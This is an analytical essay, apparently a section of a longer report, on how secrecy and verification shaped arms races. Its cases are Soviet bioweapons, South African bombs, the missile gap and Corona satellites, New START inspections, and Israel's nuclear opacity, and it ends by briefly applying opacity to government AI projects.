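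The deception probably made the offensive programme easier to justify, but nobody can show that the Soviet Union would have gone without one otherwise. Zilinskas notes that every Soviet document from the time about the programme is still classified, and that the officers who ran it have only denied it. The scientists who did talk lacked the clearances to know how the leaders made their decisions. There were also other motives. Soviet biology had fallen far behind, and biologists who wanted to bring genetic engineering into the country could get money for it by promising weapons.

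Nixon's announcement therefore did little to reassure Moscow, even though it was true and the government has since released most of the documents behind it. An outsider could verify that a particular laboratory had closed but not that no other laboratory had replaced it. Soviet officials who hid weapons work in civilian institutes may also have readily imagined Americans doing the same. As a result, only the Soviet Union raced, working hard to keep up with a programme the United States had ended. Soviet secrecy helped keep the United States from resuming that programme, but perhaps only slightly, because American leaders had already concluded that biological weapons added little to their nuclear ones.

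### South Africa

South Africa secretly built six simple gun-type atomic bombs, and none of its neighbours tried to match them. President F. W. de Klerk revealed the bombs to parliament in March 1993, after South Africa had dismantled them and joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

South Africa's secrecy about its nuclear bombs may have helped to prevent a regional arms race. An announced bomb would have humiliated the governments that opposed white rule, and might have led them to seek weapons or nuclear guarantees from Moscow. As long as South Africa admitted nothing, they could condemn it without having to respond in kind. South Africa meant the bombs mainly to influence Western governments, not its neighbours. If Soviet-backed forces threatened the country, it planned to tell those governments about the bombs privately, hoping they would come to its aid.

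But the secret was poorly kept. In August 1977 a Soviet satellite photographed what looked like a nuclear test site in the Kalahari Desert. The Soviet Union told the United States, and under foreign pressure South Africa gave up the test. African governments accused it of seeking a bomb for years afterwards, and some Nigerian politicians called for a bomb in response. These governments suspected roughly the truth but still did not race to build one. The simplest explanation is that Angola, Mozambique and the other states nearby were poor, several were at war, and none had an industry that could produce bomb fuel. If South Africa had been open about its program, they might have been angrier, but they would still have been unable to compete.

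### When outsiders worry and when they don't

Outsiders' estimates of a rival seem to depend more on their opinion of it than on how much it hides. Allied physicists who admired German science feared a German bomb, while American analysts who thought less of Soviet industry dismissed good evidence of a Soviet one. A similarly low opinion may explain why DeepSeek's model shocked the American AI industry. Experts are especially likely to be complacent when they believe a rival lacks something essential, because they can then explain away all the other evidence.

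People usually become afraid of a secret project only after they see some sign of it. Flerov got a clue when physicists stopped publishing, and Sputnik and the first Soviet atomic test frightened people who had paid little attention to years of secret work. The biological programme never gave outsiders such a demonstration, and they stayed fairly calm about it. A surprise demonstration can also cause more alarm, because people who have just learned that they were badly wrong no longer know how wrong they might be about the rest. Secrecy that keeps a rival calm for several years may therefore only delay the pressure to race.

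Analysts also tend to overcorrect for their last mistake. They overestimated Soviet missiles and then underestimated them. In Iraq, they missed much of the nuclear programme before 1991, then reported weapons in 2002 that did not exist.

None of this shows how often secrecy inflates estimates, because the famous cases are a biased sample. Garthoff lists many American errors about Soviet forces in the 1950s that never became public issues and had no important influence on policy. Analysts underestimated military spending, medium bombers and uranium, and overestimated submarines, aircraft carriers and fighters. The two best-known errors from that decade, the bomber gap and the missile gap, were both overestimates that politicians used against a president.

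Correct estimates are even harder to find in the record. Abbot Smith, a senior CIA estimator, wrote in *On the Accuracy of National Intelligence Estimates* that his audiences always asked for the agency's score and that his answer was usually "vague and unconvincing". The record is also biased in the other direction, because investigators can eventually establish that a feared weapon never existed, as they did in Iraq, but a programme that stays hidden to the end is never counted as an underestimate.

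## Satellites and data exchanges as checks on inflated estimates

The missile gap ended once American satellites, flying without Soviet permission, had photographed many of the places where Soviet missiles might have been. By 1972 the two governments had promised not to interfere with each other's satellites, and they later exchanged lists of their missiles and let inspectors check them. Their experience offers some evidence on whether a government fears its rival's forces less when it can see them.

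### How Corona worked

From 1958, the CIA and the Air Force jointly ran Corona, the first American photographic satellite programme, to replace U-2 spy planes. The Soviets could track the U-2 by radar, and they first shot one down on 1 May 1960. A July 1960 study, which the CIA (1995) reprinted in a collection of Corona documents, calculated that U-2 photographs from the previous 18 months covered 7.5 percent of the Soviet Union and only 3.6 percent of the areas where analysts most expected to find long-range missiles.

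The Air Force had been working on satellites that would send pictures down by radio, but the pictures would have been too coarse. Corona's managers decided to bring the film back to Earth instead. The satellite flew close to both poles, so each orbit crossed a new strip of land as the Earth turned beneath it. A camera swept from side to side and fed the exposed film into a capsule. After about a day the satellite tilted downward and released the capsule, and a small rocket slowed it enough to fall out of orbit. A parachute opened, and a plane near Hawaii caught the parachute with a trailing hook. Releasing the capsule one second too early or late moved the landing point by about five miles. If the plane missed, the capsule floated until a plug of compressed salt dissolved and let it sink, which kept others from recovering the film.

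The first 12 launches of the Corona spy satellites, from February 1959 to June 1960, brought back nothing. The US government told the public that they were scientific flights, and put four black mice on one of them to support the story. On 19 August 1960 a plane finally caught a capsule with film in it. According to ASPRS, a society of mapping specialists, the film showed more than 1.65 million square miles of Soviet territory, more than all the U-2 flights together had photographed.

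The first Corona cameras could show objects about 40 feet across, enough to pick out an airfield or a new railway line but not a truck. By 1967 the best Corona camera had a resolution of 5 feet. By the end of the programme in 1972, a satellite could stay up for 19 days and return 16,000 feet of film, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Corona Comes in From the Cold*.

### Why finding nothing was evidence

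The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Plesetsk Cosmodrome* reports that launch pads for the SS-6, which the Soviets called the R-7, were expensive and that crews took hours to prepare a launch. The missile weighed about 500,000 pounds and depended on railways, so analysts knew to search along railway lines. They also knew what to look for, because U-2 planes had photographed the pad at the Tyuratam test range in 1957.

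Failing to find such sites is weak evidence that they don't exist if nobody has searched most of the country. Suppose that the Soviets had built 12 launch complexes, scattered at random over the most likely areas, and that American interpreters would recognise any complex in a photograph. If the photographs covered 3.6 percent of those areas, the chance of missing all 12 would be 0.964 to the 12th power, or about 64 percent. If they covered half, the chance would be 1 in 4,096. An analyst who expected a big force could reasonably go on expecting one in the first case, but not in the second.

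Interpreters did not recognise everything the satellites photographed. Plesetsk, in the forests of northern Russia, was the only operational base for the R-7. RussianSpaceWeb, a site on Soviet space history, reports that the August 1960 film showed railway lines near there that were missing from German wartime maps. Another satellite photographed the area in December. The CIA (1964) later confirmed that launch pads were already there, but cloud, haze and poor film had kept interpreters from identifying them. Even if interpreters recognised only half of the sites in the photographs, covering half the likely areas would leave only a 3 percent chance of missing all 12.

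The method also depends on knowing what a site looks like. The first sites had a single pad served by rail, according to the CIA (1962), while those for the next missiles had two pads served by road. An analyst looking only for railway spurs might have missed the newer sites.

### From the first film to the September estimate

More than a year passed between the first film and the estimate that ended the missile gap. The delay was partly due to failed satellite missions. By August 1961, only 4 of 17 camera missions had returned usable photographs, which covered nearly half of the area that interested the agencies. Another difficulty, according to Bird and Bird, was that the analysts had to prove a negative. In December 1960, the agencies that had believed in a large Soviet force still did, although the satellites had found little to support that view.

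Other evidence suggested that the R-7 might not become the main Soviet long-range missile. On 24 October 1960 a new type of missile exploded on its pad at Tyuratam, killing Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, the head of the Soviet missile forces. Moscow Radio announced that he had died in an air crash. CIA analysts noticed an unusual number of flights into the test range, followed by three months without tests, and gradually worked out what had happened. Launches in February and March 1961 confirmed that the Soviets had a second long-range missile. They could therefore be building few R-7s while they waited for the new missile.

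Reports from Oleg Penkovsky, the Soviet military intelligence colonel who had called the great missile force a pretence, supported the same conclusion. He made contact with the CIA and the British in August 1960 and first met his Western handlers the following April. A CIA report of 16 May 1961 also recorded his warning that the Soviet Union would eventually have many missiles. A single spy can be mistaken or part of a deception, so his reports were not conclusive, but they gave analysts a reason why the photographs might show no missiles. After reading the first report, the CIA missile analyst Roland Inlow recognised that the evidence of production and deployment gathered in three years of urgent work "really hadn't been much".

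Penkovsky's reporting, including the documents he supplied, eventually filled more than 8,000 pages in translation. Among the documents was a secret bulletin of the Soviet missile forces, from which analysts learned how missile units were organised, something photographs could not have shown them.

In June and July 1961 Corona photographed two missile complexes clearly enough for interpreters to identify them. The September estimate, which the State Department published, lists five confirmed or possible complexes, two of them in places nobody had suspected. Many places analysts had suspected had none. The agencies now had good coverage of more than half of the areas most likely to have complexes. They got their low figure of 10 launchers by counting those at the test range and at one working complex, and their high figure of 25 by allowing for a few undetected complexes.

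The true number was four, so even the corrected estimate was at least two and a half times the true number. Air Force intelligence did not accept that estimate and put the figure for mid-1961 at about 50, although the new evidence had brought its figure down from at least 120 in June.

Photographs also improved the forecasts. The agencies cut their June forecast for mid-1963 by at least half, to between 75 and 125 launchers, and the actual number was 91. A complex took about a year and a half or more to build, so analysts who could see the construction could predict the force two years ahead. They sensibly declined to give any number beyond that. When they later tried to forecast further ahead, they did badly.

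The new evidence sometimes made the threat look larger. Interpreters identified about 50 sites with about 200 pads for medium-range missiles in the western Soviet Union, and the analysts concluded that they had underestimated how many of these missiles Soviet planners wanted.

By 1968 American analysts could state flatly that the Soviets had started no new ICBM complexes in the past year. The CIA's 1973 history of Corona suggests that without such intelligence a president might have been pushed into a world war. Nobody can test that claim, and the CIA helped run Corona. Better information ended the missile scare but did not stop the American build-up, as the Minuteman programme showed.

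### How watching became accepted

At a summit in Geneva in July 1955, President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union give each other plans of their military installations and let each other photograph them from the air. The Soviet leaders rejected this "Open Skies" offer, which Khrushchev regarded as a scheme for spying. His suspicion was reasonable, because the United States would have learned more from the exchange. Soviet officials could already learn a great deal about American forces from newspapers and congressional hearings, while the flights would have shown Americans how few long-range bombers the Soviet Union had. A weaker side that relies on secrecy to look stronger loses more from mutual openness than its rival does.

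The United States began flying U-2s over the Soviet Union a year later without Soviet consent. Moscow protested within days of the first flight, and the risk of further protests led Eisenhower to stop the flights for 16 months at the height of the missile gap controversy, when they would have been most useful.

Satellites caused less trouble because countries control their airspace, but no accepted rule extended that control into space, and Sputnik had already passed over the United States without permission. In 1962 the Soviet Union proposed at the United Nations that states should not gather intelligence from space. It dropped the idea the next year, by which time it had its own reconnaissance satellites. In January 1967 both countries signed the Outer Space Treaty, which does not forbid such satellites. Soon afterwards, Soraghan considered in a law article, *Reconnaissance Satellites*,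 whether these satellites could help to keep the peace.

The two governments made their acceptance explicit in 1972, in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and an interim agreement limiting missiles that could reach the other country. Under both agreements, each side would check the other's compliance by "national technical means", which are its own satellites and other sensors. Neither side could interfere with the other's sensors or deliberately conceal its forces in ways that impeded the checking. Neither had to change its existing construction practices, however, so both could continue to build weapons indoors.

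The rule against concealment makes hiding easier to interpret. Before 1972, a cover over a missile silo might have meant anything from protection against snow to a secret weapon. Under the agreements, a new cover that blocked the view could be a violation, and the other side could demand an explanation. Richard Helms, then director of the CIA, said that confidence in American monitoring had enabled President Nixon to enter the missile talks, but the United States did not publicly admit until 1978 that it used satellites for this purpose. The phrase "national technical means" was vague enough to let both governments protect their satellites without mentioning them.

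### Satellites and military disputes

If satellites calm rivals, countries that can watch or be watched from space should fight less. Early and Gartzke (2021) tested this in *Spying from Space*, using new data on which countries had reconnaissance satellites and a record of military disputes between states from 1950 to 2010. They reason that satellites make it hard to prepare a surprise attack unnoticed, so fewer governments expect one to succeed. In a Lowy Institute article, they conclude that the rise of space reconnaissance appears to have contributed to peace and stability.

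The evidence is a statistical association that could have other causes. Most countries with their own satellites have been large or rich, and several have had nuclear weapons, which may deter attacks even without satellites. Few countries have had their own satellites, so a handful of national histories can influence the result.

The study measures disputes, but pressure to race can rise without any fighting. The United States and the Soviet Union had the world's best satellites throughout the 1970s and 1980s, yet both built thousands of new warheads.

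Another limit is that a government may attack without surprise if it still expects to win. Satellites showed Russian troops massing on Ukraine's border in the months before February 2022, and Russia still invaded. Losing surprise does make an attack harder. Gartzke and Early point out that Ukrainian soldiers know where Russia is preparing to strike and can get ready.

### What photographs leave out

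Muszyński-Sulima (2023), in *Cold War in Space*, argues that satellites eliminated the lack of intelligence in the early Cold War. This is true for launchers and airfields, which are large and stay in one place, but much less true for what governments meant to do with them. Forecasts in the mid-1960s were still too low, despite good photographs of Soviet silos.

Analysts can also see a site clearly and misunderstand its purpose. Corona satellites took the first pictures of the air defence sites around Tallinn, in Soviet Estonia, and Pentagon officials mistook these and other sites for antimissile defences. Better cameras would have shown the buildings in more detail but not what they were for.

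Small objects under a roof are even harder to count, since a satellite can count silos but not the warheads on a missile inside one, let alone those in a storage bunker. The Washington Times (2026), citing Russian sources, gives a range of 5,000 to 10,000 for Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons, while American officials have usually said 1,000 to 2,000. After 60 years of satellite photography, these estimates differ by a factor of up to ten, about as much as the rival estimates of the missile gap did. Progress in a laboratory is harder to see than a stored warhead, because a new design may exist only on paper or in a computer, and the laboratory or data centre looks the same in a photograph before and after a discovery.

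### How a data exchange works

Arms control treaties covered some of what satellites missed by requiring each side to declare its forces and let the other check them. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991, counted each type of missile as carrying a set number of warheads, regardless of how many were on it. Its successor, New START, took effect between the United States and Russia in February 2011 and limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads. It counted the warheads actually on each missile, which required closer checks.

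Twice a year, each government gave the other a list of its long-range missiles, launchers and bombers, with their types and locations. Between lists, it notified the other of important changes, such as moving a missile or taking one out of service. The Russian International Affairs Council puts the average at five to six notifications a day. Each missile and bomber had a unique identifier, so a government could not get one missile counted twice by showing it to inspectors at two bases. A missile whose identifier was not on the list would have revealed a violation.

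Each side could also make up to 18 inspections a year, up to ten of them at bases with deployed weapons. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, inspectors received a list of the number of warheads on each missile, chose one missile at short notice, and counted its warheads. The hosts could cover the warheads to hide their design, so long as the inspectors could still count them.

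Ten inspections a year are few for a force of hundreds of missiles, but they can still expose a false declaration if the inspected country cannot predict which missiles will be checked. Suppose a country declares 100 missiles with one warhead each, but 10 of them secretly carry three. If each inspection picks one of the 100 at random, it has a 90 percent chance of picking a correctly declared missile. The chance that all ten inspections do so is 0.9^10, or about 35 percent, so the country has about a 65 percent chance of being exposed within a year.

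| Missiles with extra warheads | Hidden warheads | Chance of exposure in one year | Chance of exposure in three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 18% | 45% |
| 10 | 20 | 65% | 96% |
| 30 | 60 | 97% | over 99.9% |

A government could probably hide four warheads for a year, but four would hardly change the balance, and hiding enough to change it would be very risky.

Random inspection also lowers the number of warheads a cautious rival has to prepare for. Without inspections, a planner who assumes the worst must allow for three warheads on each of the 100 missiles, or 300 in total. After three years of inspections that find nothing wrong, he can be fairly sure that no more than about 10 missiles have carried extra warheads throughout, and can prepare for about 120 warheads, even though the other side has not disarmed at all.

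The calculation assumes that the cheat cannot remove the extra warheads after the inspectors choose a missile and before they arrive, which is why short notice matters. It also covers only declared missiles, because the inspectors choose from a list of them, so a country still needs satellites to search for undeclared bases.

### The end of New START

The checks stopped years before the treaty ended. Inspections paused during the Covid-19 pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023. Chatham House's *The US and Russia’s nuclear weapons treaty is set to expire* (2026) reports that the United States followed, which ended the data exchanges too.

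The Moscow-based Russian International Affairs Council says Russia had a security reason for its decision. The treaty obliged Russia to report where its heavy bombers were while Ukraine was attacking Russian airbases, apparently with help from American intelligence. The council calls this the final straw. Russia had plenty of other motives for putting pressure on Washington during the war, but the complaint is plausible, since a list of locations that reassures a rival in peacetime can help it choose targets in a war.

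Both governments continued to signal that they were keeping to the main limits, and Chatham House finds no evidence of large-scale breaches. One analyst quoted by The Washington Times believes that Russia has drastically increased its stockpile, and argues that nobody can tell how many warheads are on a missile "unless you're Superman". He is right about that, so the lack of evidence is only weakly reassuring. Satellites would probably have detected many new silos, as they would have detected a large R-7 force in 1961, but probably not warheads added to existing missiles. However, being unable to count the warheads is not evidence that Russia has added any, so his conclusion is a worst-case inference.

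In September 2025 President Putin proposed that both countries keep to the limits for a year after the treaty expired. President Trump at first said this sounded like a good idea, the Nuclear Threat Initiative reports, but in January 2026 he said "if it expires, it expires" and promised a better agreement. The treaty lapsed on 5 February 2026, leaving the two countries without a binding limit on their long-range nuclear weapons for the first time since 1972.

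Michael Elliott, who represented the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff in the New START negotiations, says in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* that intelligence estimates will become less precise without inspections. He thinks military commanders could then become more cautious and ask for more. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* similarly warns of a competition driven by worst-case planning. The federation has long campaigned for arms control, but Elliott's prediction matches the earlier planning example, in which greater uncertainty raised the planning figure.

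It will be hard to tell how much of any American build-up comes from the loss of these checks, because China is also expanding its forces. The Pentagon estimates that China has just over 600 warheads, nearly three times as many as in 2020, and expects it to have 1,000 by 2030. China never joined New START, so it never exchanged data under the treaty. In October 2023 a commission appointed by Congress had already recommended preparing to put more warheads on American missiles, because it expected the United States to face Russia and China together. The Trump administration says future arms control is impossible without China, according to Straight Arrow News' *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses*.

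The United States and Russia still have satellites, so neither is likely to misjudge the number of the other's silos as badly as American analysts did in 1961. But the 1972 rules against interfering with satellites and hiding forces from them, which New START had carried over, lapsed with that treaty. Russia could now build shelters over its missile bases without breaking the treaty, and American analysts would again have to guess why.

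## Israel's undeclared nuclear arsenal and its neighbours' response

New START gave each side facts about the other's weapons. Israel, by contrast, has confirmed nothing about its nuclear weapons for more than half a century, and many people credit this silence with discouraging its neighbours from building their own. If they are right, a government can sometimes reduce race pressure by refusing to confirm what others already believe.

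### What opacity means

The historian Avner Cohen writes in *Israel’s Nuclear Opacity/Exemption* that, under opacity, Israel's government neither affirms nor denies that the country has nuclear weapons and refuses to say anything factual about its nuclear activities. It also avoids acts that would confirm the arsenal, such as an announced test. Israeli journalists may mention the weapons only if they attribute the information to "foreign sources", as Cohen explains in *Israel* (2008).

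Many writers call this policy "ambiguity", which wrongly suggests that outsiders doubt the weapons exist. INSS, an Israeli research institute, calls it a "diplomatic fiction", because the world's decision-makers assume that Israel has nuclear weapons. Outsiders are unsure how many, though. Ramberg's *Wrestling With Nuclear Opacity* cites estimates from 60 to more than 400 bombs. So a neighbour that is certain the arsenal exists can still make a worst-case inference about its size.

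In the early 1960s, outsiders did not know whether Israel was building a bomb. Israel's policy then was ordinary secrecy, with some deception, and it shifted to opacity only as the secret leaked.

### The 1969 understanding

Israel began its weapons programme in the mid to late 1950s with French help, at Dimona in the Negev desert. CNN's *60 years of denial about Israel’s nuclear weapons program* (2026) recounts that an American diplomat noticed the construction site from a helicopter in early 1960, and an Israeli official told him it was a textile factory. American intelligence worked out the truth within months. American officials then visited Dimona regularly but never found the underground plant that separated plutonium for bombs. According to an Israeli documentary cited by CNN, the Israelis walled off the lift to the plant before the inspectors arrived.

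Cohen (2020) reports in *Duplicity and Self-Deception* that Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor, met Israeli officials in January 1965 and came away nearly certain that Israel had begun a weapons project. By then Israel was promising that it would "not be the first to introduce nuclear weapons to the Middle East". To keep this promise credible, Prime Minister Levi Eshkol prohibited a full test. Israel secretly assembled its first crude devices just before the war of June 1967. In November 1968 its ambassador in Washington, Yitzhak Rabin, suggested to American officials that "introducing" a weapon meant testing or declaring it, so an untested, undeclared bomb did not count.

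The new Nixon administration debated whether to stop the programme. *DOD's Paul Warnke Warned in Early 1969* (Burr and Cohen, 2014) describes a near consensus among senior officials that an Israeli bomb was a threat. Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, told him in July 1969 that Israel would probably have ten nuclear-armed missiles by the end of 1970, according to The Washington Times (2009). The administration's best means of pressure was to withhold a pending delivery of Phantom fighter jets, but Nixon declined to do so.

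Nixon met Prime Minister Golda Meir on 26 September 1969. No written record of the conversation is available, so historians have reconstructed the agreement from officials' later actions. The National Security Archive's *Israel Crosses the Threshold* (2006) concludes from later documents that Meir promised "no test, no declaration, no visibility". In return, the United States ended the visits to Dimona and stopped pressing Israel to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which all but five members promise not to have nuclear weapons. Kissinger accepted a private Israeli assurance that Israel would remain a non-nuclear state, and told Nixon that having it on record would help to justify relaxing the pressure. Few officials knew about the deal, and in mid-1970 a State Department official was still trying to schedule the next visit.

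The understanding has outlasted several disclosures. In September 1979 an American satellite detected a flash over the South Atlantic that, according to Cohen, was apparently a small Israeli nuclear test, but Washington said it could not confirm its cause. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Dimona, gave a British newspaper photographs and details of the plant. Israel imprisoned him but still did not confirm that it had nuclear weapons. Cohen writes that every American president since Nixon has reaffirmed the policy, including Donald Trump at his first meeting with Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu in 2017.

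### Why silence might calm a neighbour

The argument for opacity concerns domestic politics in Arab states. Their governments have known about the Israeli bomb for decades and would learn little from a declaration, but it would give their citizens and political opponents an event to react to. Cohen reports the common claim that Egyptian and Saudi leaders would then face popular pressure to challenge Israel's nuclear monopoly. As long as Israel says nothing, a leader who can't afford a bomb or doesn't want one can avoid the question of whether to build one.

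Israel's silence similarly helps the United States, which tells other countries not to build nuclear weapons and would look hypocritical if Israel acknowledged its arsenal. According to CNN, acknowledgement might also trigger sanctions or arms embargoes designed to punish countries that seek the bomb.

American officials believed this argument at the time. In 1975 a congressman asked the State Department what it knew about Israel's programme. The CIA was prepared to say it believed Israel had already produced nuclear weapons. State Department officials wanted a much vaguer answer, because a leaked admission "would have the effect of fact" and cause political trouble in the Middle East and among allies.

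The history of India and Pakistan is some evidence that the worry was justified. By the late 1980s both countries could build nuclear weapons, and neither admitted having any. India tested several in May 1998. Pakistan's government, under intense public pressure, tested its own about two weeks later, although it had learned little about India from the Indian tests. The two countries' silence had postponed this public contest, but Pakistan had already built its bomb in secret during that time.

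Cohen thinks opacity was justified in 1969, but that its supporters exaggerate how necessary it is now and overlook its drawbacks. For example, Israel treats any substantial official discussion of its weapons as a threat to opacity, so it cannot take part in serious negotiations to limit them.

### Egypt's choices

Egypt was the neighbour most likely to respond. It had the largest Arab army and population, and it fought Israel in 1956, 1967 and 1973. In December 1960, days after news of the Dimona reactor broke, President Gamal Abdel Nasser declared that if Israel made a bomb, Egypt would get one, whatever it took. He also threatened to attack first. Opacity is supposed to prevent public commitments like Nasser's, which followed a disclosure.

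Egypt did much less than Nasser had promised. It got a Soviet research reactor that was far too small to support a weapons programme, and hired German engineers to develop missiles that never worked well. It reportedly asked the Soviet Union and China for help with a bomb, and both refused. In the mid-1960s it planned to buy a large power reactor but never did. Egypt signed the NPT on 1 July 1968, the day it opened for signature, but would not ratify it while Israel stayed out. It ratified in February 1981, two years after making peace with Israel, although Israel's position had not changed.

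These dates weaken the case that opacity was the main reason for Egypt's restraint, because Egypt's nuclear ambitions had largely faded by the time Nixon and Meir met. When Egypt was most interested in a bomb, it was reacting to a suspected project that Israel had not fully defined. The Arms Control Association's *Crossing the Threshold* shows that in 1966 and 1967 Israeli leaders had not decided whether to produce weapons or trade the programme away in a deal with Egypt or the United States.

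Other explanations fit the dates better. Egypt spent heavily on a war in Yemen from 1962, and in 1967 it lost the Sinai oilfields and the income of the Suez Canal. It had no domestic source of bomb fuel, and no foreign supplier was willing to provide one. In the 1970s President Anwar Sadat moved Egypt from the Soviet side to the American one. After the peace treaty with Israel, Egypt received large amounts of American aid, which a bomb programme would have endangered. It ratified the NPT partly so that it could buy foreign power reactors.

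Opacity may still have made restraint easier after 1969. Because Israel never made Sadat publicly accept its nuclear arsenal, he could sign a peace treaty that left the arsenal untouched. It is hard to imagine him signing it just after an Israeli nuclear test. But opacity did not prevent an Egyptian bomb, since Egypt was in no position to build one.

### Dimona and the 1967 war

A hidden project can also provoke an attack, and some writers think Dimona helped to cause the war of 1967. Egyptian jets flew over the area that May, which alarmed Israeli leaders. But *Missing the mark* (Elbahtimy, 2018) examines Egyptian decisions during the crisis and concludes that Dimona played only a marginal role. Egypt had long worried about Israel's nuclear ambitions, but it slid into war through miscalculation, without a deliberate plan to destroy the reactor.

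Isabella Ginor and Gideon Remez argue that Moscow may have provoked the 1967 war to destroy Israel's nuclear programme, by falsely accusing Israel of preparing to attack, according to Clark's review of their book, *Foxbats over Dimona*. They rely partly on a Soviet pilot's accounts of reconnaissance flights over the reactor, but such flights do not show that Moscow started a war to destroy it. In *Did the Soviet Union Deliberately Instigate the 1967 War*, Elbahtimy finds that Egyptian sources suggest the fighting surprised Moscow. His account fits the usual view among historians, as the Wilson Center describes it, that the war resulted from a series of mishaps and missteps.

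If Elbahtimy is right, Nasser's 1960 threat is a poor guide to what Egypt did. The crisis seems to have had more effect on Israel, which crossed the nuclear threshold because it feared for its survival.

### The weapons that opacity did not prevent

In 2003 the Israeli strategist Zeev Maoz criticised the policy in an article called *The Mixed Blessing of Israel's Nuclear Policy*. He argued that the arsenal had not deterred the Arab attack of 1973 and had encouraged other countries in the region to seek chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. He proposed that Israel give up its bombs as part of a zone free of all such weapons.

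Considerable evidence supports Maoz. Egypt, Syria, Iraq and Libya all acquired chemical weapons. Egypt still refuses to join the treaty banning them as long as Israel stays out of the NPT, and Syrian officials described their chemical weapons as an answer to Israel's nuclear ones. Iraq, Libya, Syria and Iran also had secret nuclear programmes at various times. Israel's official silence therefore did not keep other governments from responding to its arsenal, and they could do so without waiting for public pressure.

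Israel was not the only reason for these programmes. Egypt first used chemical weapons in Yemen, against opponents who had no connection with Dimona. Iraq used them against Iran and Iraqi Kurds. Iran revived its nuclear work in the 1980s, while fighting Iraq. Governments also had reason to blame Israel for weapons they wanted anyway.

The Jewish Press (2004) objected that Maoz ignored Arab hostility and that Iran had pursued nuclear weapons as a member of the NPT. Iraq, Libya and Syria had done the same, so Israel had good reason to doubt that a regional ban would protect it. Maoz defended his proposal against Louis René Beres, an American scholar of nuclear strategy, in an exchange published as *Correspondence* (Beres and Maoz, 2004).

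This objection weakens the case for disarmament more than it weakens Maoz's claim about the arms race. But his evidence concerns the effects of having the bomb, while defenders of opacity argue that announcing it would have made matters worse. Israel has never announced its arsenal, so nobody can directly compare the effects of secrecy and announcement there. South Africa's neighbours also stayed out of a race with an unacknowledged arsenal, but they were even less able to compete than Egypt was.

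### When doubt can replace weapons

Baliga and Sjöström (2008), in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, use game theory to ask when a country can deter an attack by leaving others unsure whether it is armed. In their model, a small power decides whether to pay for a weapons programme, which may fail, and then whether to admit inspectors, who never make mistakes. A big power then decides whether to attack.

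The big power may be a dove, which would not attack even an unarmed opponent; a hawk, which would attack even an armed one; or an opportunist, which attacks only if the small power is unlikely enough to be armed. The small power doesn't know which type it faces. There is also a small chance that the small power is "crazy", meaning that it might, for example, share its weapons with terrorists. Even an armed country therefore has a reason to stay silent, because a big power that learns of the weapons may conclude that their owner is crazy and attack. So the unraveling that Grossman found among sellers of apples need not happen.

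In this model, inspections can increase the spread of weapons. Once inspectors report that a small power is unarmed, an opportunist cannot credibly promise not to attack it. The small power expects this, so it tries to arm. Without inspections, doubt about whether it is armed gives an unarmed country some protection, so it has less reason to acquire weapons.

The table shows a made-up case that satisfies the model's assumptions. The big power's gain from attacking an unarmed country is equally likely to be anything from −5 to 5, and its gain from attacking an armed one is 6 lower. It loses 1 if it leaves weapons in normal hands and 10 if it leaves them in crazy hands. One small power in ten is crazy, and half of all programmes succeed. The programme costs 45 percent of the benefit it can be expected to bring in a war, and an unarmed country that is attacked loses 1.1 times what weapons would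 save it.

| | Weapons always revealed | Weapons never revealed |
|---|---|---|
| Small power starts a programme | 100% | 38% |
| Small power becomes armed | 50% | 19% |
| Attack on an armed small power | 9% | 45% |
| Attack on an unarmed small power | 50% | 45% |

Ambiguity cuts the chance that the small power is armed from 50 to 19 percent and leaves both countries better off on average. But it also raises the overall chance of an attack from about 30 to 45 percent, because a big power that cannot see any weapons knows there are probably none.

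The benefit also depends on what weapons cost. In this example, if a programme cost less than about 30 percent of its expected wartime benefit, the small power would always start one, with or without ambiguity. If it cost more than 46 percent, a normal small power that could not hide its weapons would not try to get any, and the big power would do better to insist on inspections. Baliga and Sjöström also find that under some conditions only opportunists demand inspections, because hawks and doves have already made up their minds. The demand then prompts the small power to arm.

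The model fits Iraq before 2003 better than it fits Israel today, because Israel is known to be armed. Saddam Hussein had no weapons of mass destruction by then, but he refused to remove all doubt because he thought doing so would encourage his enemies to attack. The model also leaves out third countries that might arm in response, so it can't be used to test whether Israel's opacity calmed Egypt.

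### Pressure on the policy since 2025

Israel kept silent about its own nuclear weapons when it went to war in June 2025 over Iran's nuclear programme. It attacked Iran again, jointly with the United States, on 28 February 2026 (i24NEWS, *30 House Democrats Demand Transparency on Israel's Nuclear Capabilities Amid Iran War*, 2026). In May, 30 Democratic members of Congress, led by Joaquin Castro, asked the State Department to end its silence about Israel's weapons. They argued in a letter that Washington cannot have a coherent policy on Iranian and Saudi nuclear programmes while it ignores Israel's weapons (Office of Rep. Joaquin Castro, 2026). Castro told CNN that the United States was fighting beside Israel without knowing when Israel would use them. If so, Israel's secrecy leaves even an ally guessing about its intentions.

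Officials have come close to acknowledging the arsenal. When Castro questioned Secretary of State Marco Rubio in June, Rubio answered that "most of the world assesses that they do". In a speech in July, Netanyahu mentioned a "textile factory" meeting with the head of Israel's Atomic Energy Commission. Neither was a formal declaration, so these remarks do not show how Israel's neighbours would react to one.

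Some Israelis want more disclosure to deter enemies better. In June, while Iran still had no bomb, the BESA Center (2026), an Israeli research centre, called for a gradual shift to "selective nuclear disclosure". Matthew Kroenig, a nuclear strategist at Georgetown University, told CNN that an announcement might increase the pressure on other countries in the region to follow. Saudi Arabia would be a better test of his view than Egypt was in the 1960s, because it has far more money and its nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States was before Congress in November.

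### What an AI project could copy

A government could treat an AI project much as Israel treats its nuclear weapons. Foreign intelligence services would know that the project existed and roughly how capable it was, but officials would not confirm what its best model could do. With no announced breakthrough to answer, leaders elsewhere could more easily resist calls for a crash programme. Sputnik and the first Soviet atomic test suggest that visible demonstrations make such calls harder to resist.

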